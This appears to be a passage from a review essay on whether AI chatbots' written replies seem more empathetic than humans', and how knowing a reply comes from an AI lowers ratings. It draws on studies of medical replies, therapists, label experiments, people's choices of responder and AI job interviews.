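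Armbruster and colleagues' study also illustrates the problem with approval described in the previous section. Physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's replies potentially harmful, but patients still rated those replies highly. This suggests that patients' ratings do little to separate safe advice from unsafe advice. It isn't a reason to trust the human experts' replies instead, because ChatGPT gave fewer harmful suggestions than they did.

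Another weakness is that most of the scales were single questions that nobody had validated. The exception is the multiple sclerosis study in the table, in which 1,133 patients used the CARE measure, a ten-item questionnaire about how well a clinician listens, understands and involves the patient. ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead for AI among the pooled studies. Perhaps single questions pick up a general liking for long, polite replies, which a more detailed questionnaire filters out, but one study with only four patient questions can't establish that.

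A high empathy score does not always mean that raters prefer the reply. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but evaluators chose the physicians' replies 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. They also rated the physicians' replies as more useful.

Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Four of the 15 used Reddit posts, which may come from desperate people who can't get timely care. In two others, a human expert reviewed the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so it is hard to know how the chatbot would have done alone.

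In only two of the 15 studies did clinicians reply to their own patients, with access to their records. The SMDs were 0.48 and −0.99, both below the pooled average. Two studies are too few to show that an existing relationship makes clinicians' writing warmer, but most of the studies compared chatbots with professionals who had no relationship with the patient.

Jeremy Howick, a co-author of the review, blames working conditions. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025), he argues that health systems have made empathy nearly impossible by burdening doctors with paperwork, protocols and burnout. "We shouldn't be surprised when the bot wins", he writes. (He also writes that the raters used "validated assessment tools", which his own review contradicts.)

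If Howick is right, these studies are an unfair test of how much empathy humans can put into writing, though they may still fairly reflect what patients can get. Someone who messages a clinic will hear from whoever is on duty, in whatever time that person has. Two studies from 2025 come closer to showing whether the advantage of AI would disappear if clinicians had more time.

### Crisis volunteers and therapists

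For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five members of the public, chosen from ten for their compassionate writing. In the last two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants read a human and an AI reply to each account, rated how compassionate each was on a five-point scale and picked the better one.

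GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the crisis volunteers' when participants did not know the source, and participants picked GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. When the researchers labelled both replies truthfully, the lead fell by more than half, to 0.38 points, but participants still picked GPT-4's reply 62% of the time. The next section examines the effect of labels.

The crisis volunteers did no better than the selected members of the public. Their training may not carry over to writing, since they normally talk to callers by telephone, where a good crisis worker might spend the first five minutes mostly asking questions and leaving silences. Five people may also be too few to represent a profession.

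These raters were third parties too, but Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the recipients themselves also found AI replies more supportive, as long as they did not believe an AI had written them. Third-party ratings may therefore not badly misrepresent first impressions.

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 experts, most of them clinical psychologists, and told them that they were competing with ChatGPT. Each had a month to answer nine vignettes about couples in therapy, with no word limit. The experts then voted for the best human reply to each vignette, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's. A panel of 830 Americans rated the selected replies on five statements, such as whether the reply was caring and understanding.

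Panel members could barely tell therapists' replies from ChatGPT's. They correctly identified therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They rated ChatGPT's replies higher, with an average total of 27.72 compared with 26.12 for the therapists'.

Hatch and colleagues report this as a very large effect (*d* = 1.63, where *d* is a form of SMD), but the gap is only 1.6 points on a scale from 5 to 35, or about a third of a point per statement. An SMD of 1.63 implies a standard deviation of roughly one point. In another of their analyses, the predicted ratings have a standard deviation of about three points, which would put the SMD nearer 0.5. ChatGPT also had help, because its instructions defined the five qualities the panel would rate. The therapists knew what the comparison was about, but they probably wrote as they would to a client.

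Even so, this doesn't fit well with the idea that humans lose only because they are rushed. These therapists had a month, a contest to win and colleagues to pick out their best work, and they at most came close to matching the AI.

### What raters reward

AI replies are rated higher partly because chatbots reliably include things that people leave out. Ruben and colleagues had 11 students, who did not know that AI was involved, score the Reddit replies for 13 features. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, reassurance and signs of active listening. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, with the doctors' averaging 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot's 1.11.

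Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, also looked at the order of these moves. They sorted what supportive replies say into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and found a sequence that AI replies tend to follow. A reply may open with an expression of emotion. It then paraphrases and validates, sometimes adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information, then alternates between more reassurance and more advice.

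Here is an invented example of a reply to someone whose manager mocked them in a meeting: "I'm so sorry to hear that. It sounds as though your manager humiliated you in front of the whole team, and anyone would be upset. You're stronger than you think. It might help to write down what happened while it's fresh."

The sequence matched between 83% and 90% of replies from three models, but only 40% of replies by people with psychology degrees. Those figures somewhat overstate how well the template fits, because the researchers had built it from the same replies. When they tried it on new replies from three newer models, it matched 60% to 83%. It matched 6% of popular comments that Reddit users wrote in answer to the same posts. More than two-thirds of those comments included some self-disclosure, such as a similar experience, but none of the AI replies in the first sample did.

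In the Association for Psychological Science article, the psychologist Mark Thornton says he thinks a model does something like averaging the many human attempts at comfort in its training data, so the clumsy parts cancel out. Similarly, when hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight in 1906, their average was closer than most of the individual guesses. If he is right, AI replies should be both better than the typical human reply and more alike, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found both.

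Length may also matter. In Hatch and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. When the researchers used software to score the replies for empathy, ChatGPT led by 0.75 standard deviations. After they adjusted for length and for the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types, the lead fell to 0.25 and was no longer reliable. However, the estimate was very imprecise because there were only 36 replies. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, full-length ChatGPT replies outscored those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but deliberately brief ones did not reliably outscore them.

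But AI replies can score higher without being longer. Gueorguieva and colleagues paid people to write the most empathetic replies they could. These averaged 234 words and scored 3.71 out of 5, while replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and scored 4.14. The three models led by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, about half the pooled figure for health professionals. That range is close to the 0.54 Gueorguieva and colleagues cite from Ong and colleagues' 2026 work, which combined 19 effects, all in favour of AI. Studies with different raters and questions are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the largest leads come partly from busy clinicians writing short replies, and that a smaller lead remains when people have time to write.

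This evidence does not prove that raters reward the template itself. Gueorguieva and colleagues show that people like AI replies and that these replies follow a template, but they did not test whether replies that follow it score higher. Researchers could test this directly by rearranging human replies to fit the template, without adding content, and seeing whether their ratings rose.

Raters' impressions of written replies bear on the argument that care is convincing because it takes effort. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' final experiment, participants rated GPT-4 above the crisis volunteers for understanding, validation and caring, with the widest lead for caring. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found a similar pattern for advice, with participants scoring AI advice above human advice for understanding (4.17 compared with 3.50) and motivation to help (4.28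 compared with 3.93). Text produced without effort can evidently look caring, so if people can detect the effort behind real care, they must do so from something other than a single written reply.

Replies also earn little credit for asking questions in this format. Only 1% to 11% of the AI replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample contained a question meant to understand the person better. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, because those implied that the conversation had continued. A friend who hears "my manager humiliated me" might well ask "What happened?" That would score badly as a standalone reply, but it could start a much better conversation.

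### Repeated conversations and speech

A template is hard to spot from a single reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the predictable rhythm of AI replies will become noticeable after several interactions, but they did not test this. Participants in the study by Ruben and colleagues each read one reply, and those in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues read at most ten from the AI, each responding to a different account, while someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will read hundreds of replies, all addressed to them.

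Familiarity might not spoil the effect. Few mourners object to hearing "I'm sorry for your loss" again and again, and a chatbot with memory may adapt to its user, which these experiments did not allow. But mourners hear those words from different people, most of whom came to the funeral for their sake. A chatbot may start to sound automatic when it tells the same user "it's completely understandable that you feel this way" for the fifth time in a week.

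Ratings of single replies also miss coordination, the component of rapport that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expected to matter more as a relationship develops. One reply can show attention and warmth through paraphrase and validation, but coordination needs at least a few turns. In the inflammatory bowel disease study that Richter describes, raters also saw excerpts from consultations with several turns, and in those they judged ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians and worse overall. The study tested GPT-3.5 in one specialty, and the chatbots in use by late 2026 are several generations newer. They may handle long conversations much better, but ratings of single replies would not show whether they do.

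Speech raises the same difficulty. Howcroft and colleagues note that telephone calls make up 26% of appointments with British general practitioners, yet none of their 15 studies compared voices. The hospital reception study came closest. Software transcribed what patients said, GPT-3.5 produced a reply under human supervision, and the system converted the reply into audio. But the raters judged only the written transcripts, so a nurse's tone of voice could not affect her score.

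## Experiments that change only the label

People who use a chatbot usually know that no human is replying. Label experiments test how much this knowledge matters, which blind ratings cannot do.

The most informative version crosses source with label. Researchers collect replies from AI and from people, then label some of each kind truthfully and some falsely. If *h* is the average rating of human replies under a human label, the four groups should score as follows:

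| | Label: "human" | Label: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | *h* | *h* − *L* |
| AI wrote it | *h* + *S* | *h* + *S* − *L* |

*S* is the lead that AI replies have because of their wording, and it comes from comparing the rows, where the words change but the label doesn't. *L* is the label penalty, which comes from comparing the columns, where the same words are believed to have a different author.

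The table holds only if an AI label lowers the ratings of AI and human replies by the same amount. If it lowers one more than the other, source and label interact, and the bottom-right cell needs an extra term. Without an interaction, a truthfully labelled AI reply is rated *S* − *L* higher than a truthfully labelled human one, which is the comparison most users face. The two replies tie when the source and label effects are the same size.

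### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to record a description of a complicated situation they were dealing with. Either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, or another participant then wrote a reply. The researchers told the human writers to make the person feel understood, and matched the length of Bing Chat's replies to theirs. The people who had described their situations later returned to read and rate the replies, which were labeled, truthfully or falsely, as written by AI or a human. Unlike the third-party raters in the previous section, they were rating replies to their own problems.

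The AI replies made people feel more heard, and the AI label made them feel less heard. A Korean university course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiment and Statistical Analysis Practice"), gives a re-analysis of the study's open data from 455 people. Its output implies that AI replies scored about 0.60 points higher than human-written ones on a seven-point scale and that the AI label lowered scores by about 0.70. There was no sign that the label's effect differed between human-written and AI replies (interaction p = 0.94).

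The two effects therefore almost cancelled out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe the result this way, saying that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

The re-analysis also shows where the label did most damage. For two groups of roughly equal size, the SMD is about 2√(*F* ÷ *N*), where *N* is the number of people and *F* is the test statistic that compares the variation due to source or label with the variation left over. Applying this to the published *F* values gives:

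| What recipients rated | Lead for AI replies (SMD) | Cost of the AI label (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately the reply captured what they said | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Feeling heard | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Feeling connected to the responder | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Recipients were fairly willing to accept that an AI had understood what they said, but much less inclined to feel connected to it. Connection is the closest of these three measures to rapport.

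### Identical replies under two labels

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote every reply and the label attributed it to either a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive under a human label, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held for short and long replies, for different delays and for different models. The design gives a precise estimate of the penalty from an AI label, but it cannot show whether AI-written replies are rated higher than human-written ones.

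In the first of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) gives the original study's penalty for the AI label as a standardized mean difference of 0.34 for empathy and 0.43 for questions about mutual warmth, mutual trust and a shared sense of being uplifted, which come close to measuring rapport.

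Rubin, Li and colleagues also tested the three components of empathy separately. The penalty was much larger for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them than for replies that showed understanding. To take an invented example, "I'm hurting with you" would lose more under an AI label than "You feel torn between your job and your father". Their first study did not show this difference, but a later one did. In Zhao's data, the label also clearly lowered perceived sharing and caring but had no statistically significant effect on perceived understanding (p = 0.078).

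This is roughly what the costly-effort argument predicts, whereas general distrust of AI should lower ratings of understanding just as much.

Participants were also willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. However, people describing a recent experience for a study may be more patient than someone who needs to talk right away.

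Some participants who saw a human label suspected that the human had used AI. The more they suspected it, the less empathy and support they perceived. In Zhao's smaller sample, the link between suspicion and lower ratings was not statistically significant. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so it could have lowered the ratings, but a reply that felt flat could equally have made the reader suspect AI. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) has the same ambiguity. Mental health clinicians guessed at about chance level whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, yet they gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written.

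"Human" may also be too broad a category. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, had people evaluate messages about a birth or a terminal illness that were attributed to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People valued messages less when they were attributed to an emotionally distant source or an artificial one. In the experiments by Yin and Rubin and their colleagues, the supposed human was a stranger from the internet. The advantage of a friend over a chatbot could be much larger than in those experiments.

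### Closeness between strangers

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured something more like the start of a friendship. They recruited 492 students in Germany for the Fast Friends Procedure, an exercise in which two strangers take turns answering questions about themselves. Participants answered each question and then read their partner's answer to it. At the end, they showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost fully overlapping.

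Their partners' answers already existed, but the students believed the exchange was live, and the software added random pauses to make it seem so. Six sets of answers came from students who had done the exercise in a laboratory. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google model instructed to invent six students and answer as them.

In the first of two linked experiments, every partner was labelled as human. After "deep talk", in which people answered questions such as what their most treasured memory was, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with humans. After small talk, it averaged 3.82 with the AI and 4.33 with humans, but that difference was not statistically significant.

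Kleinert and colleagues trace the AI's lead to self-disclosure. On a software count of words about oneself, emotions and social life, the AI's deep-talk answers scored 38 and the humans' 32, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. A person who opens up to a stranger risks being mocked or exploited, but an AI posing as an invented student does not. The lead therefore depended on the chatbot posing as someone with a past, which the AI never did in its replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample.

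The second experiment varied the label and used only deep talk, with 334 of the students. Across both sources, closeness averaged 4.17 under a human label and 3.72 under an AI label (p = 0.028).

The full title of the paper adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which can be true only if the AI's lead depends on the label. The reported averages imply a lead of 0.63 points under a human label and about 0.05 under an AI label. These averages are imprecise because each of the four groups had only about 80 people, and the test of whether the label changed the lead (the interaction) was not significant (p = 0.155). If the label had no effect on the lead, a change at least this large would occur by chance in roughly one experiment out of six. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.2 to 1.4 points. The AI label may have eliminated the lead, reduced it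 or left it unchanged, so the title's claim is stronger than the test supports.

Most of the penalty for the AI label was there almost from the start. Participants also rated closeness before the deep talk began, after three warm-up questions about their partner's name, home and studies. From there, closeness rose by 1.21 points under a human label and by 1.03 under an AI label, so the slower rise accounts for only about 0.18 of the final gap of 0.45. Kleinert and colleagues reasonably used the final scores for their main tests, because people's initial attitudes to AI are part of what they wanted to capture. But people who believed they were talking to an AI still grew closer to it almost as quickly as people who believed their partner was human.

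Participants also put in less effort when they thought their partner was an AI, writing 182 words on average compared with 198 when they thought it was a human. People who wrote more felt closer, and Kleinert and colleagues suggest that lower motivation explains why the AI label reduced closeness. But people may also have written more because they already felt close.

The experiment is a limited test of rapport because the answers were pre-written. No partner reacted to anything a participant had said, so there was no real coordination. A live exchange would probably have helped a good human listener most, but it might have helped a newer model just as much.

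### When the two effects cancel

Perry, Inzlicht and their co-authors describe source and label as "two dueling effects" in *AI-Generated Empathy*. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg found the two effects less evenly matched in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They asked people to rate advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending, using the 50 GPT-4 texts and 50 human texts from a larger collection that earlier readers had found most human-sounding.

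GPT-4 kept its lead for understanding and motivation to help, described in the previous section, whatever the label, and it also led for quality. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500, advice with an AI label scored lower for quality (3.60 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and for emotional empathy (3.08 compared with 3.41). Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a penalty was only limited.

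That conclusion depends partly on the study's strict threshold, which counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.01. In the second experiment, the p-values for the label's effect on understanding and on motivation to help were 0.04 and 0.012. By the more usual threshold of 0.05, the label affected all four ratings. The data therefore show a clear advantage for one source and a smaller penalty from the label.

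Emotional empathy was the only measure on which GPT-4's advice did no better than human advice. Participants judged whether the author seemed to have felt or lived through something similar. Because GPT-4 had no lead here to offset the penalty for an AI label, truthful labels would put humans ahead on this measure.

The study by Ruben and colleagues of answers to medical questions on Reddit shows the opposite extreme. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy under a physician label and 3.30 under a chatbot label. The doctors' replies averaged 2.58 and 2.33 under the same labels. An openly labelled chatbot scored 0.72 points higher than an openly labelled doctor. After the researchers excluded people who failed checks such as recalling the label, the physician-label groups were about twice as large as the chatbot-label groups. If the groups started out equal, the people who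 remained may not be comparable.

The table lists the studies that varied source and label independently. The source lead is averaged across labels, and the label penalty is averaged across sources. The last column is the lead minus the penalty.

| Study and outcome | Scale | Source lead for AI | Label penalty | AI's lead with truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues: feeling heard | 7 points | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
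| Kleinert and colleagues: closeness after deep talk | 9 pictures | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment: quality of advice | 5 points | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Ruben and colleagues: empathy of medical replies | 5 points | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The penalty is nearly identical in the bottom two rows, but the source lead is almost twice as large in one as in the other. Whether the AI or the humans do better under honest labels seems to depend largely on how good the human replies are. Volunteer doctors writing a few quick lines do clearly worse than the AI, while strangers asked to make someone feel understood do about as well.

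The rows also differ in who did the rating. In the top two, people judged a partner or responder who was addressing them, while in the bottom two they judged a reply to somebody else. The results don't clearly show that the label matters more to the person receiving the sympathy, though that would make sense. The penalty was about 0.5 standard deviations for feeling heard, but only 0.24 for closeness, slightly less than the 0.26 for the quality of relationship advice.

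A label can also change what people feel *for* the author. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) had people read personal stories matched to one of their own. Without labels, readers empathised more with stories that ChatGPT had written for them than with real ones (4.30 compared with 3.96). When the researchers named the author, the score for ChatGPT's stories fell to 4.02 while the score for real ones barely changed (3.93), and the difference was no longer significant. If rapport needs feeling on both sides, users may hold back some of theirs once they know that no person is there to receive it.

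### Doctors who sign AI drafts

In ordinary medical practice, an AI can draft a reply to a patient's message, which a clinician then checks and signs. If the clinic does not mention the AI, the patient is in the same position as Ruben and colleagues' participants who read a chatbot's reply labeled as a physician's. That combination of source and label scored highest of the four.

Disclosing AI involvement would probably remove most of the benefit of putting a doctor's name on advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human together with an AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and the joint label lowered it by 0.26, so adding a human to the AI label made no detectable difference.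 A second study produced the same pattern.

These results suggest that an openly disclosed draft would score about as well as a chatbot's own reply. That is around 3.3 on Ruben and colleagues' scale, well above the 2.58 for forum doctors writing unaided. A clinic that cared only about ratings would still use the drafts without disclosing them, which is one argument for the labelling laws covered in a later section.

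Neither study involved patients hearing from their own doctor. A woman who has seen the same doctor for ten years might be hurt to learn that an AI wrote his message about her biopsy, or she might not mind as long as he had read it carefully. The wording of the disclosure could also matter, because "human + AI" can mean that the doctor wrote the message and an AI checked the grammar, or that he glanced at a finished AI text and clicked "send".

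Reis and colleagues' results also complicate the argument that people miss only effort and care. The AI label lowered perceived reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it lowered perceived empathy, although readers found the advice just as easy to understand. At least in medicine, some of the penalty looks like ordinary distrust, which good experience with AI could reduce.

### Repeating the label

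People easily forget or ignore a single notice. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw the label three times, but 288 of 931 still could not correctly recall their instructions. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot, and failures fell to 103 of 616.

The penalty also grew. Averaged across the two sources, it rose from about 0.17 points to 0.31 for quality and from 0.13 to 0.33 for emotional empathy. Both analyses included only people who had recalled the label correctly, so the increase isn't just a result of fewer people missing it. The comparison is between two separate groups of participants, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a reminder both informs people and keeps the information in mind while they read.

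Whether that is good depends on the reminder's purpose. If it is meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a friend, a larger penalty might count as success. But a lonely person who feels less heard after a reminder has lost some comfort without gaining human company. Kleinert and colleagues' participants also wrote less to a partner they believed was an AI, and a chatbot can give only limited help to someone who tells it little. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* raises the possibility of a nocebo effect, in which a treatment works less well because the patient expects it to.

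However, the same paper cites evidence that some patients disclose more when they know they are talking to a machine, possibly because they are less afraid of being judged. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also cite a study of 25-minute conversations in which people who disclosed emotions benefited similarly whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

Reminders may also protect people from influence less than hoped. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), 94.6% of the participants who saw an AI label on a political message believed the label. AI-written messages moved views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label reduced this by only about one point compared with a human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may be warier when a chatbot appeals to their affection than when it argues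 about policy. Still, a reminder might take away some of the comfort of a conversation and leave most of its influence.

All of these experiments were short, and participants had no history with the partners or messages. Someone who has talked to a companion app every night for a year already knows it is an AI, and a reminder during a bad night might add nothing or feel like a rejection.

### Whether the penalty is fading

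If the penalty for an AI label comes from unfamiliarity, it should have shrunk since 2023. The most direct check is Zhao's 2025 replication of the first study by Rubin, Li and colleagues, because it used nearly the same procedure with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 272 participants rated replies 9.15 out of 10 on average under a human label and 8.46 under an AI label. The SMD was 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original.

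This result doesn't suggest that the penalty is fading, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the true penalty could have fallen by a third or doubled. Zhao's participants were also much older, with a median age of 46.5 compared with an average of 28.4 in the original study, and older people may be slower to warm to chatbots.

Festor and colleagues suggest that the weak penalty they found might reflect a real change, as people grow used to pleasant exchanges with AI. They also offer methodological explanations, such as their use of single-question measures and unusually human-sounding texts. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI generally gave higher ratings, but controlling for those attitudes did not change the main results.

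Longer trends are visible only in research on AI products more broadly. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. *Descriptive Statistics*, the file of results behind that analysis, divides the effects by period:

| Type of response | 2015–2019 | 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements about the AI | −0.31 | 0.02 |
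| Feelings about the AI | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour towards the AI | −0.32 | −0.19 |

Aversion shrank on all three measures, disappearing from people's judgements but persisting slightly in their feelings and behaviour. Similarly, participants in the study by Yin and colleagues marked AI down less for accuracy than for connection.

But the trend is weak evidence about sympathy. The most recent studies date from 2023, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and many dealt with matters such as investment or management. The studies also generally did not hold the words constant, so part of the improvement could come from better AI. Aversion also varied with the method, averaging 0.38 when the same people responded to both a human and an AI, and 0.19 when separate groups responded to each. Someone who confides in a chatbot at home rarely has a human reply to compare with the chatbot's.

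A convincing test would follow the same people as they took up chatbots and repeatedly measure their penalty for messages labelled as AI. Researchers would also need to report the ratings under each label, not just the gap between them. If people begin to assume that AI generated every message, as Perry warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, the penalty could shrink just because they no longer valued the human label.

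## What people choose when they know who is replying

Someone with a problem usually has to decide whom to tell before seeing any reply. In most of the label experiments, researchers made that decision for participants. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants decide and labelled every reply truthfully.

### Two decks of cards

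In the first of four studies, 152 adults read 20 short accounts of suffering and imagined themselves in each. In one, you go to tell your father how much you care about him and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants then drew a reply from a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI" and rated it. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones. The second study repeated this with 196 students. The third, with 195 students, used the stronger human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues collected, some of them from crisis volunteers.

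In the fourth study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 adults to describe six experiences from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply, and to choose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. Participants knew that they would receive real replies to two of the six. A different stranger, recruited online, wrote each human reply.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Trials in which people chose the human | AI's lead for empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead for perceived effort (5-point scale) |
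|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Selected writers and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Strangers, about participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

(The first study's empathy figure averages six ratings, including comfort and connection.)

People chose the human more often in every study, yet rated the AI's replies higher. These findings need not conflict, although Wenger and colleagues call them a paradox. A person may want something from a particular source even if it is no better, as some people do when they buy a handmade chair.

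The preference for the human is modest. A share of 57% means choosing the human about 11 times in 20, compared with 10 for someone who is indifferent. Students in the second study seem to have shared this slight preference, rather than being divided into firm believers in human empathy and firm believers in AI empathy. If every student had chosen the human with a probability of 57.8% each time, about 69% of them would have chosen the human in most trials, 14% would have split their choices equally and 17% would have mostly chosen the AI. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%.

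With 20 draws and nothing to lose, many people would try both decks out of curiosity, which might mask a stronger preference. The fourth study is better evidence because participants made all six choices before reading any replies, and about their own troubles. The average was about the same, but people differed more: 48% mostly chose a human, 26% mostly chose the AI and the rest split equally.

The ratings have a different weakness because people rated only the replies they had chosen. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of the two sources, so the AI's lead does not simply come from AI enthusiasts giving generous scores. But if people chose the AI for, say, a sprained ankle and a human for a bereavement, the AI had the easier task. People who never chose the AI also never rated it, including 13 of the 195 students in the third study, who avoided it in all 16 trials. If all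 195 had shared the same slight preference, probably none would have avoided the AI every time.

Random assignment avoids this problem. When Yin and colleagues used it, truthfully labelled AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard. The AI's lead in Wenger and colleagues' studies may therefore partly reflect who chose it and when. The lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. It was large over the research assistants, who each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people, and much smaller over the strangers in the fourth study, who each wrote one reply to a real person.

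### Effort as people perceive it

Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort the responder had put into each reply, which bears on Perry's argument that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort. The results supported part of her argument, since replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic. In the second study, one extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 extra points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But participants in all four studies thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

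It is hard to know what people meant when they attributed effort to the AI. In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Wenger says people may have answered as if the AI were human, or may really have perceived effort. A long, detailed reply can look like a lot of work even to a reader who knows a machine produced it in seconds. Perry's argument concerns what the responder gives up to reply, so a better question would have been how much time or energy the reply took from the responder. People may also have credited effort to any reply they liked, which would produce the same correlation.

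The AI did not reliably beat the better human replies on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed. These measures are closer to rapport than ratings of the text's empathy, and the results may help explain why people kept choosing humans.

Cameron told Penn State that frequent AI users did not tend to choose AI empathy more often. This is some evidence against the idea that the preference for human empathy comes from inexperience with AI. The human writers were all strangers. Cameron suggests that people might accept a clumsier reply from a best friend, but these studies did not measure how much clumsier it could be.

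### Job interviews with an AI recruiter

People's choices look different when the conversation is a means to something else, such as a job. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose.

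The AI interviewer was a voice agent that combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Applicants heard at the start that they were speaking to an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes.

Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, even though 61% of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower in quality. The share of applicants still in the job after a month was also higher with the AI, at 5.42% compared with 4.62%. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and could have judged them more leniently. If so, the extra hires should have been weaker, but they seem to have been at least as likely to stay as the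 others. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI, a result in the opposite direction from Wenger and colleagues'. But this mostly doesn't measure a liking for AI conversation. Applicants could speak to the AI whenever they wanted, even straight after receiving the invitation, while a human recruiter had to find a time. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because if applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Among people who had come to a recruitment centre in person, for whom scheduling probably mattered less, 69% still chose the AI.

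Applicants who chose a human scored higher on the later tests, averaging 3.37 out of 6 for language compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI. Perhaps stronger speakers expected to impress a person, or weaker ones feared being judged by one.

The trial does not clearly show that AI is better at rapport. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, people rated the AI interviews as less natural than the human ones, though about as comfortable. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Transcripts also showed that applicants in AI interviews used fewer "backchannel" cues, the short signals of attention or agreement, such as "mm-hm", that people commonly use to coordinate with each other. But in the human interviews, applicants who used more of these cues were less likely to get an offer, so using fewer did no harm by the recruiters'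 standards.

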